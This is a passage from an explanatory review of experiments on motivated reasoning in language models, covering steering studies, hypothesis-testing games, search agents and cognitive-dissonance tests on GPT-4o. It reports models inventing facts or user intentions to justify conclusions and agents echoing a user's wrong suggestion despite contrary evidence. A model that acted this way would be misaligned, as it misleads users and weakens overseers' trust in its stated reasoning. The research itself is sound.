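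The model's justifications were often poor. Two other models classified how the reasoning had changed, and agreed on 58 of the decisions that had flipped towards using a tool. They judged that the model had invented facts, values or user intentions in 53 of these, and that it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak reason in the other 5.

Cox and colleagues found cases in which models reached a conclusion without even a poor justification. They steered five models away from correct answers and had GPT-5 mini examine the reasoning. Sometimes the models invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes they stated the facts correctly but ignored them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected that same statement. In 148 of 200 sampled steered responses, GPT-5 mini judged that the conclusion didn't follow from the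 stated reasons.

A strict justification constraint would not allow this. But Cox and colleagues steered the models at every step, including the one where they wrote the final answer, so the steering may have forced some answers directly. Strong steering also made the models less coherent. On GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, the same method had almost no more effect than an arbitrary push. The results show that a small model can give an answer its reasons don't support, but not that it would do so because of a goal it had acquired in the ordinary way.

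### Algebra and obvious hazards

If a model needs a plausible justification, a goal should have less influence where the wrong answer is harder to defend. Mirtaheri and Belkin report that their models resisted hints most often in algebra and switched answers considerably more often on common-sense questions, which fits this prediction. A wrong answer to an algebra problem is hard to defend without making a visible mistake, but it is usually possible to argue for several answers to a question such as where a person would keep an umbrella.

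But a model that only weighed evidence would show the same difference, even if it had no goal and did not need an excuse to switch. Suppose an expert picks the right option 70 per cent of the time and each of three wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. On a question of common sense, the model gives its favourite option a 60 per cent chance, the option the expert will choose 30 per cent, and the other two 5 per cent each. After hearing the expert's answer, it should by Bayes' rule put 75 per cent on that answer and switch. On an algebra problem it has solved, the model gives its own answer 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. If the expert picks one of the others, the model should still be about 92 per cent sure of its own answer and keep it.

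*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning was more likely to misrepresent the basis for an answer when the model's prior belief was weak. A directional goal can sway a weak belief more easily, but so can any other influence. Anthropic's cosine example is ambiguous in the same way. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it had no result of its own to compare with the user's answer, and it could also write down any figure that fit that answer.

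The profit experiment has the same problem. Every model escalated unambiguous hazards, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, with or without a profit objective, according to So, who gives no figures. The models may have escalated these hazards because they had no excuse for dismissing them. But a fire hazard is also more certain and more urgent than a slow rise in accidents, so a model that weighed danger against cost would escalate it too. The ambiguous documents all contained a reassurance, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done without one.

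These results show that models tend to resist a hint or an objective when the competing evidence is strong, but they don't show that models need a justification. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg came closer to showing that people need one, in an experiment where they defined traits precisely. None of the experiments on models has similarly removed the justification while keeping the evidence and the goal the same.

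## Do models search for evidence that favours one answer?

Selective search should be easy to observe in an agent that uses search, because the software can record every query the model writes and every page it opens. The record is harder to interpret, because people also search one-sidedly when they have no stake in the answer.

### The 2-4-6 task

In the classic demonstration, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

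The rule was that the numbers increase. Only six students announced it correctly the first time. Most of the others announced something narrower, usually that the numbers go up in twos. A student with that idea who tries 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 hears "yes" each time, because the numbers in both sets also increase.

For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. The six tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while those who were wrong averaged fewer than four. After students learned that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it more than half the time.

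Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the name was misleading. They described the students as using a positive test strategy, examining cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right. Whether this strategy can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Two possible true rules illustrate this when the hypothesis is "increasing by 2".

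| Numbers tried | Fit the hypothesis? | Answer if the rule is "increasing" | Answer if the rule is "consecutive even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes | No, which refutes the hypothesis |
| 2, 4, 7 | No | Yes, which refutes the hypothesis | No |

If the rule is "increasing", only a set that breaks the hypothesis can refute it, but if the rule is "consecutive even numbers", only a set that fits the hypothesis can. With the second rule, somebody who kept trying sets like 2, 4, 7 would hear "no" every time, as they expected, and never discover the mistake. Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than those 2, 4, 6 suggests.

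Positive tests are often the better choice in ordinary life, because the things people try to explain tend to be uncommon. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, 50 of whom have it. If she examines one of the people she picked out, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding someone healthy, which refutes the hypothesis. If she examines one of the other 900, she has less than a 6 per cent chance of finding a case she missed. In general, when a hypothesis picks out as many cases as really have the property,

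chance that a positive test refutes it / chance that a negative test refutes it = (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *p* is the share of all cases that have the property. Here *p* is 0.1, so a positive test is nine times as likely to reveal the error.

Klayman and Ha conclude that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases you expect to lack the property, or testing the cases most likely to prove you wrong. A person with an accuracy goal needs only the second. The two coincide in the 2-4-6 task, where the students' usual strategy worked badly. The task gave the students no reason to want the rule to be "increasing by 2".

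### Rule games for language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the task into a game for language models. Each game begins with three numbers that fit four different rules, such as "all odd" and "at least one multiple of three". One of the four is the hidden rule. The model states its current guess, tests a set of numbers, learns whether the set fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 tests. Another model turned each guess into a short computer program that checked whether the next set tested fit the guess.

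The study tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they played both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Each played 80 games. All eleven mostly tested sets that fitted their current guess. Their ratios of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. They found the rule in 6 to 73 per cent of games, and models with higher ratios tended to find it more often.

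Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had designed for people. One was to pick a feature of the last example and test a set with the opposite feature. The other labelled sets that fit the hidden rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED", and asked for a rule for each label. In the six thinking-mode runs, average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent with these instructions. In the five runs without thinking, success rose by 6 percentage points with the opposites instruction and fell by 6 with the DAX and MED instruction.

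The DAX and MED version helps people too. People given it treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and looked for examples of each, which led them to the answer. Klayman and Ha report that people given this version made even fewer negative tests than usual, so it doesn't make them try harder to prove themselves wrong.

Thinking mode also improved success without more disconfirming tests.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
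|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

*Success in finding the rule, and the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, from Jhaveri and colleagues.*

The two larger models improved with thinking even though their first guesses were right less often than without it. They may have drawn better conclusions from the answers they got.

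Another check suggests that the ratio matters less than the main results imply. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of twelve possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. In the two larger models, the opposites instruction roughly doubled the ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but the success rate stayed at 79 per cent in one and rose only from 77 to 79 per cent in the other. In the smallest model, the success rate rose from 69 to 78 per cent. When the possible rules are listed, the most useful test is one that about half of the remaining rules would allow, and it matters little whether the current guess is in that half.

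Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise this study for not tracking how each guess related to the true rule. They designed 100 word games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. In one, the model sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates, but the hidden category is "animals". A model that guesses "vertebrates" and keeps naming vertebrates will always be told that they fit. It has to try an invertebrate, such as a beetle, to find its mistake.

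Twelve models played, with up to 20 turns a game. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, succeeding in 75 per cent of games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were positive. Among models without special training in reasoning, 66 to 82 per cent of tests were positive, and the best of these models succeeded in 41 per cent of games. Across all twelve, the correlation between success and the share of positive tests was −0.78. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a model classify each guess, and found that almost every model made guesses that were too narrow more than half the time, which matters because only a negative test can refute such a guess.

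Reasoning models generally made more negative tests here, whereas thinking mode led to fewer in the number games. But the studies made different comparisons. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared groups of models that differ in much more than whether they reason first.

They call negative testing the primary driver of success. But a model that tries a beetle has probably already thought of "animals", so having the right answer in mind may lead it to run the negative test. Failure also had other causes. In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about the words themselves, such as their first letter.

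### A wrong name in the question

An agent that searches documents can miss contrary evidence in more ways than a player of number games. It may fail to retrieve the evidence, retrieve it but not open it, or open it and still answer wrongly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) measured each step in ten models.

The researchers wrote 1,000 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and used 200 of them for this experiment. In one collection, the question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, based on first-hand records from the time, named Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer. Three others, based on later records, named Maren Corvane. The agent could take eight actions. Each action either ran a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short extracts,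 or opened one document. In some trials, the user only asked the question. In others, the user added that they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

| Model | Correct answer | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
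| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 0% |

*Changes in percentage points when the user suggested the wrong name, and how often agents still gave that name after opening a document against it, from Xiao and Yu.*

The suggestion had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

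GPT-5.6 Luna mostly went wrong at the first step. Without a suggestion, it retrieved at least one document supporting the right answer in 76 per cent of trials, but with the wrong suggestion it did so in about 20 per cent. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 per cent. A query naming Corvane is a positive test. Because the search tool matched keywords and the documents on the two sides used different vocabulary, such a query tended to return documents that named her. Searching for the suggested name might do less harm on the open web, where a page refuting the claim that Corvane wrote the tables would probably mention her.

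Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence, but the wrong suggestion from the user cut how often it then opened that evidence from 77 per cent to 39 per cent. This is the closest parallel to the experiments in which people choose articles from a list of titles. With the wrong suggestion, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 still opened the evidence in most trials, but they were more likely to give the wrong name once they had opened it. MiniMax then gave the wrong name 23 per cent of the time without a suggestion and 45 per cent of the time with one.

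Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions to the agent's system prompt: to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen.

| Model | Opened counter-evidence, told to search against its hypothesis | Correct, told to search against its hypothesis | Opened counter-evidence, told to read both sides | Correct, told to read both sides |
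|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

*Changes in percentage points compared with no added instruction, when the user suggested the wrong name, from Xiao and Yu.*

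Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next opened more counter-evidence when told to search against their hypothesis, and their accuracy rose by about as much. Telling agents to read both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only Corvane's name doesn't know of an alternative to read about. GLM-5 became far more accurate without opening much more counter-evidence, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, but they show that an agent can consult both sides and still reach the wrong answer.

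### Work on a dead end

People sometimes persist with a failing plan because they have already put work into it, and some psychologists attribute this to feeling responsible for the plan. If something similar happens in models, a model should persist more with its own failing plan than with someone else's.

Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that took four steps to answer. One asked which organisation the curator of the invented Norwick Trials had founded. Before the agent began, they filled its record with ten unproductive searches about the organising committee. They then checked whether the agent tried a different line of search. For comparison, they gave other agents a record with the same structure and about the same length, but with searches on unrelated subjects.

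Qwen3-Next changed direction in 87 per cent of trials with the unrelated record, but in only 23.5 per cent with the dead-end record. Seven other models also changed direction less often with the dead-end record, by 4 to 17 percentage points. MiniMax always changed direction. The content of the earlier work therefore mattered, not just its length.

Xiao and Yu also gave models a short summary of the same dead-end steps, described either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in how often any of the ten models changed direction, and for eight they could rule out a difference of more than five points. Qwen3-Next changed direction 8 points less often when the work was described as the other assistant's. This could have been chance, and a feeling of responsibility would produce the opposite effect.

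The null result makes it less likely that these models persist because the work is theirs. A more ordinary explanation is that a record full of searches about the committee leads a model to run another, whoever did the earlier ones. But only a sentence in the prompt identified the work as the agents' own, and they may not have treated it as theirs. The comparison also covers only where an agent searches next, not whether models judge an argument more favourably when they wrote it.

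### What the agent read and what it could have read

A search can favour one answer even when the agent starts with no hypothesis. In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu gave the agent only three actions and a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document above the right one made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

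In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine how such effects build up in deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report with citations. An early document can affect what the agent searches for next, what it opens and when it stops. The report may then accurately describe everything the agent read and still misrepresent what was available.

Xiao and colleagues give each available document a score between −1 (strongly against a claim) and +1 (strongly for it). The average over all the documents is the conclusion they support together, and the average over the documents the agent opened may be quite different. To estimate the first average from a single search, they predict every document's score in advance and correct the prediction using what the agent read:

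estimate = average predicted score + (1/*K*) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)]

The sum runs over the documents the agent opened. *N* is the number of documents available, and *K* is the maximum number of search rounds. For each opened document, *p* is the probability that the agent would choose it, and *s* is the probability that the search would last until that round. An opened document therefore counts for more if the agent was unlikely to open it.

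Suppose two documents support a claim (+1 each) and two oppose it (−1 each), so the true average is 0. The agent opens just one, choosing each supporting document with probability 0.4 and each opposing one with probability 0.1. The average score of what it reads is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If all the predicted scores are 0, the formula gives 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 after a supporting document and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 after an opposing one. The agent opens a supporting document 80 per cent of the time, so these estimates average out to the true value of 0. A single estimate can still be badly wrong, so Xiao and colleagues pull the corrected figure back towards the prediction.

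If another search policy favours the opposing documents just as strongly, the agent reads evidence with an average score of −0.6, and switching policies changes that average by 1.2. But the corrected estimates average 0 under both policies, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the difference. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in general, a method that recovers the same correct average whatever the search policy can't also measure the policy's effect. To find out how much a policy biased the search, an experimenter has to change the policy and run the search again.

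They tested the correction on a public agent called Open Deep Research, in 216 searches on 36 disputed claims. The search results listed either supporting or opposing documents first. After the agent had opened two documents, reversing the order changed the average score of what it had read by 0.58. The correction reduced this difference to 0.07 and cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. However, much of the gain in accuracy came from the predictions, since using them alone gave an error of 0.24.

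To measure the effect of the policy itself, they ran 4,800 searches of medical studies with two other models. In each search, either the agent or a random process chose which documents to open, and the search either ended when the agent decided to stop or ran for ten rounds. When they repeated the searches, the agent's choice of documents had a fairly consistent effect on a given question (an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs), but its stopping decisions did not (about 0.10). As expected, the differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the effect of the agent's choice of documents (0.24 to 0.27).

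Kunda's account of people emphasises how they choose evidence, while Kruglanski's emphasises when they stop looking for it. These agents had no preferred conclusion, so the results don't favour either theory. But the design could separate the two processes in an agent that did prefer a conclusion.

### Is there a wish in any of this?

None of these experiments gave a model a reason to prefer one answer. The number and word games asked models to find a hidden rule, and the deep-research audit changed only how agents searched and the order of the results. A model that keeps testing "vertebrates" has a hypothesis, but not necessarily a goal of reaching that conclusion.

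One result from the number games suggests that one-sided testing is partly a habit that training can change. Jhaveri and colleagues took the tests Qwen3 32B had chosen when given the opposites instruction and trained the model to imitate them without that instruction in the prompt. Its success rate rose from 41 to 64 per cent in the number game, and from 57 to 77 per cent in a different game, in which it had to work out which objects switch on a machine.

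The wrong name in the search experiment is the closest thing to a stake, because a model might have the goal of agreeing with the user. Xiao and Yu say that their results are compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. They also asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, which improved accuracy in GLM-5 but had no detectable effect in the other eight models they analysed. A hypothesis may matter more when it comes from the user. But the people and events were invented, so the models had little basis for forming a definite hypothesis.

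The separate steps are more informative about this than the final answers. Luna and Sol rarely kept the user's answer after reading evidence against it, though one would expect them to if they tended to favour answers that please the user. Luna gave the wrong name in 12 per cent of the trials in which it had opened such evidence, compared with 19 per cent when the user had suggested nothing. The first figure is based on only 41 trials, and trials in which Luna found the evidence despite the suggestion may be unusual. Still, the simplest explanation for most of Luna's errors is that it copied the suggested name into its queries.

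MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 more often gave the user's answer after opening evidence against it, so it is more plausible that they were aiming to agree with the user. But there were three documents on each side, so a model that ignored the difference between first-hand and later records would have found the evidence tied, and could reasonably have used the user's opinion to break the tie. The user had also asked for a check, so a model aiming to please had some reason to report that the name was wrong.

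Kunda suggested that a wish can bias a search just by determining which question people ask themselves. If so, positive testing could still be part of how a directional goal works. In Luna's case, the user supplied the question. But a model that had a preferred answer and searched for it by name would probably find much the same one-sided evidence, and the record of its search would look the same.

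## Does a model defend a view because it wrote it?

A model's earlier text could act somewhat like a goal if it led the model to defend what it had said. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since the 1950s. In 1959, Leon Festinger and J. M. Carlsmith gave students the dull job of turning pegs, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the job as more enjoyable than those paid $20.

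Festinger explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Students paid twenty dollars had a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but those paid one dollar didn't, so they made sense of what they had said by deciding that the pegs had been quite interesting. On this account they had a directional goal, because they wanted a belief that would remove the discomfort.

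Many later experiments used essays. In an induced-compliance experiment, the researcher gets people to argue for something they don't believe and then measures their attitude. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) explains that somebody who opposes single-payer healthcare but volunteers to write an essay in its favour often comes to like it more. If their employer orders them to write the essay, their opinion usually doesn't change, because the order is enough to explain what they did.

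Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on motivation, called self-perception theory. People often work out their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, much as an observer would, and a freely written essay is better evidence of its author's opinion than one written to order. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, on how people's avatars affect their behaviour, reports that psychologists eventually found Bem's theory useful for cases where people's feelings are vague and Festinger's for cases where people clearly act against their beliefs. So even in people, a larger shift in attitude after a free choice doesn't by itself show that they wanted to change their minds.

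### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr and colleagues tried induced compliance on GPT-4o in October 2024, through the ChatGPT website. In the 150 conversations of their first study, the model wrote an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution in statistics. They told the model in the prompt that it could freely choose a side, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other.

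They then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The model answered each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so one rating couldn't affect the others. They also told the model to give its "true perceptions" rather than base its answers on the essay.

The essays had a large effect anyway. Lehr and colleagues combined the ratings into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score averaged 1.04 after an essay supporting Putin, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an essay opposing him.

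The second study included 900 conversations. Half of the prompts offered the same choice, and the others gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

*Average standardised rating of Putin, from Lehr and colleagues.*

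Offering a choice made the ratings more extreme in both directions. The effect was large after essays for Putin (*d* = 0.98) and small after essays against him (*d* = 0.25). Lehr and colleagues call this asymmetry illusory, because the choice wording seemed to raise ratings slightly whatever the model wrote about. When each essay group is compared with its matching control group, choice added 0.29 to the effect of a positive essay and 0.27 to that of a negative one. But this correction relies on a difference of about 0.1 between the two control groups, which could be due to chance.

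The gap in ratings between positive and negative essays was 3.2 standard deviations without a choice and 4.2 with one, far more than in experiments on people. This comparison can overstate how much more the model's ratings changed, because *d* divides the difference by how much ratings vary within each group. People start with different opinions of Putin, while 150 conversations with the same model probably vary much less, so even a modest change in the ratings can produce a very large *d*.

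### What the choice effect could mean

According to *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Steven Lehr had expected a simpler result, that praise of Putin earlier in a conversation would make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect. They accept that it may explain why ratings shifted even when the model was given no choice, a condition in which people usually change little. About three quarters of the gap in ratings between positive and negative essays was already present without a choice.

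The researchers argue that carryover from the essay can't explain the rest, because its praise of Putin should carry over equally whether or not the model chose to write it. To check whether the model simply wrote better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, though not that it is conscious or feels any discomfort.

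This argument assumes that only the tone of the essay can carry over. But the words "freely choose" and "I insist" are also in the context and can affect how the model uses the essay. Tetlock's accountable participants took an essay as a sign of its author's opinion only if the author had chosen the side. A model trained on human writing could have learned the same connection between choices and opinions, and could therefore continue writing as somebody who likes Putin. This explanation would be close to Bem's theory and would not require the model to have a wish.

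The two wordings also differ in more than whether they offer a choice. One is a polite explanation of why the researchers need a certain kind of essay, while the other is an order, stated twice. The order may make it more obvious that the essay is only an exercise, and so make the model more likely to follow the later instruction to disregard the essay.

Dissonance also requires the essay to conflict with the writer's existing view. In some conversations, GPT-4o described Putin as a slightly to somewhat bad leader. If that was roughly what it would have said without any essay, writing against him didn't contradict its view, and Festinger's theory gives no reason for the ratings to fall. Yet they fell almost as far after negative essays as they rose after positive ones. If the correction for the control groups is right, choice also mattered about equally for both kinds of essay, which is odd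 if only the positive essays created a conflict.

### Who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window isn't a rival hypothesis, because everything a model writes, and so any effect of choice, depends on its context. Small changes in a prompt often alter a model's answers in surprising ways, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the choice effect is any different.

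The researchers repeated the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. They used the chat website, then OpenAI's programming interface, and finally a single block of text containing the whole exchange, with a label attributing the essay to the model or the user. In every version, the ratings of Putin shifted toward the view in the essay, whoever wrote it.

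In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence from the supplied essays.

The authorship experiment tests whether a model has to write an essay for its ratings to shift. The ratings shifted even when the model hadn't written the essay, so the shift in the first study is poor evidence of dissonance. But Lehr and colleagues had already allowed for that possibility and based their argument on the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues didn't vary. A shift in both conditions also doesn't rule out some extra effect of writing the essay.

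The choice experiment tests whether the instructions before an essay change its effect. Since the model wrote every essay itself, the results can't show whether choice mattered because the essay was the model's own. A user could instead supply the same essay and say that a stranger freely chose to write it. If this also had more effect than an essay the stranger was ordered to write, reading about a choice would be enough to produce the difference.

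Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o was imitating a well-known experiment. The wording that offered it a choice follows published dissonance studies, and its training data may include many descriptions of what participants do next. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran classic experiments on conformity, anchoring, framing, sunk costs and group favouritism, and named the experiment in only some of the prompts. In the conformity experiment, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B never gave their wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but gave it 83 per cent of the time when the prompt did. In some of these answers, it stated the correct line first. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case.

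So a model can produce a textbook effect when it is more or less prompted to. This doesn't explain Lehr's results very well, because those prompts didn't mention dissonance, and the conformity in Bose's study disappeared without the name. A model might still recognise an experiment from its design alone. Bose leaves that question for later work.

### Actors built on rival theories

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) instead built the psychological theories into simulated participants. A small model, Gemma 2 9B, played characters with invented memories and personalities, while a game master described what happened to them. Before each action, a fixed series of prompts led the character through the reasoning that one theory proposes.

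The Festinger actor listed the character's attitudes and beliefs and looked for conflicts between these and the character's behaviour. If it found a serious conflict, it wrote three ways to resolve it, picked the most plausible and added the resulting thought to the character's memory. For example, a character called Priya found the peg task boring but agreed to praise it for $5, and then decided that $5 was reasonable for a quick favour. A second actor followed Elliot Aronson's theory, in which a conflict matters only if it threatens people's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Bem actor worked out what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in and what such a person would do, without looking for conflicts.

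Matyas and colleagues ran 50 simulations in each condition, with the payments raised to $5 and $200 to allow for modern prices.

| Condition | People, 1959 | Festinger actor | Aronson actor | Bem actor | Model without a theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment for praising the task | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large payment for praising the task | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
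| No request to praise it | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

*Average enjoyment of the peg task on a scale from −5 to 5, from Matyas and colleagues.*

All three theories reproduced the main result, that people enjoyed the task more after a small payment than after a large one. They did about as well with a 1975 experiment in which people waited ten minutes expecting to have to eat a dead worm. When the experimenter then offered to let them measure the worm instead, 80 per cent still ate it. Between 60 and 86 per cent of the simulated participants also chose to eat it, depending on the theory. Without a theory, the model always chose to measure the worm.

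Matyas and colleagues conclude that the effects came from the steps they added, not from the language model, and contrast this with Lehr's approach. But the model without a theory rated the peg task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher after agreeing to praise the task than when it hadn't agreed. This looks similar to the shift in GPT-4o's ratings when it had no choice, although the payment could also have raised the peg task ratings.

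The matches with human results aren't good evidence for any of the theories, because the researchers adjusted the simulations until the results matched. Early characters treated turning pegs as a mindfulness exercise or questioned the ethics of making people eat worms, so the researchers gave characters memories of finding the pegs tedious and of considering $5 a very small amount. The researchers also told the Festinger actor that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of undoing it.

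The simulations are more useful for showing that a model could produce the human pattern without anything like a wish to be consistent. The Bem actor had no step for noticing a conflict or feeling uncomfortable about it, yet it matched the 1959 ratings at least as well as the Festinger actor. The three actors differed mainly when characters first wrote about a personal value, which tends to reduce attitude change in people. Doing this reduced change in the Aronson actor whatever the value, but in the other two only when the value suited the task, such as helpfulness before a request for a favour.

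### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model's earlier answer can affect its next one even when that earlier answer is a single letter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and could change its answer. The researchers left its first answer in the prompt in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. This comparison would be hard to make with people, because they can't forget on request what they have just said.

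Gemma changed its first answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. When Gemma received advice that contradicted its first answer, it changed 85.0 per cent of hidden answers and 39.2 per cent of visible ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible.

A model can reasonably keep its answer if nothing new has come up, but it shouldn't become more confident, because its own answer contains no information that it couldn't work out from the question. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. When Gemma received no advice, its confidence was about right with its answer hidden and 21 percentage points too high with its answer visible.

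The model could have been copying the letter without reconsidering the question. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time and its own answer 8.8 per cent of the time, so it wasn't only copying. But it kept a plainly wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, some of which included advice in favour of that answer. Copying could matter more on the questions about cities, where the model is less sure of the answer.

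Gemma also gave too much weight to advice against its answer, whereas a model defending that answer should have discounted the advice. Suppose the model is 70 per cent sure and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should drop by 20 points, to 50 per cent. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence typically dropped about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would leave it at 18 per cent. With its answer visible, the drop was still about twice as large as it should have been, after a correction for the boost from seeing the answer. People who want to keep a view usually look for faults in the evidence against it. Gemma seems instead to have had two separate tendencies, one to repeat what it had said and the other to overreact to disagreement.

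Other models also give up their stated views fairly readily when those views are open to argument. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use "cognitive dissonance" more broadly, for any conflict between a model's stated view and new evidence. They had four models rate 12 health claims, then showed the models opposing claims with sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The models hardly changed their ratings of clearly false claims, but changed their ratings more for claims that were exaggerated or too absolute. The models had rated every claim beforehand, so stating a view wasn't enough to make them keep it.

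Whether a prompt describes a view as the model's own may matter more than whether the model wrote it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested this on moral questions with positions the models hadn't originally preferred. Models stuck to such a position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement. The word "your" accounted for this, since removing it weakened the effect, while removing "Note that" made no clear difference. This gives Lehr and colleagues some support, because attributing the same position to the model changed its effect. But "your" could also suggest that the user expects consistency. The effect was much weaker in the five newer models tested, and the search agents discussed earlier showed no detectable preference for continuing their own work over somebody else's.

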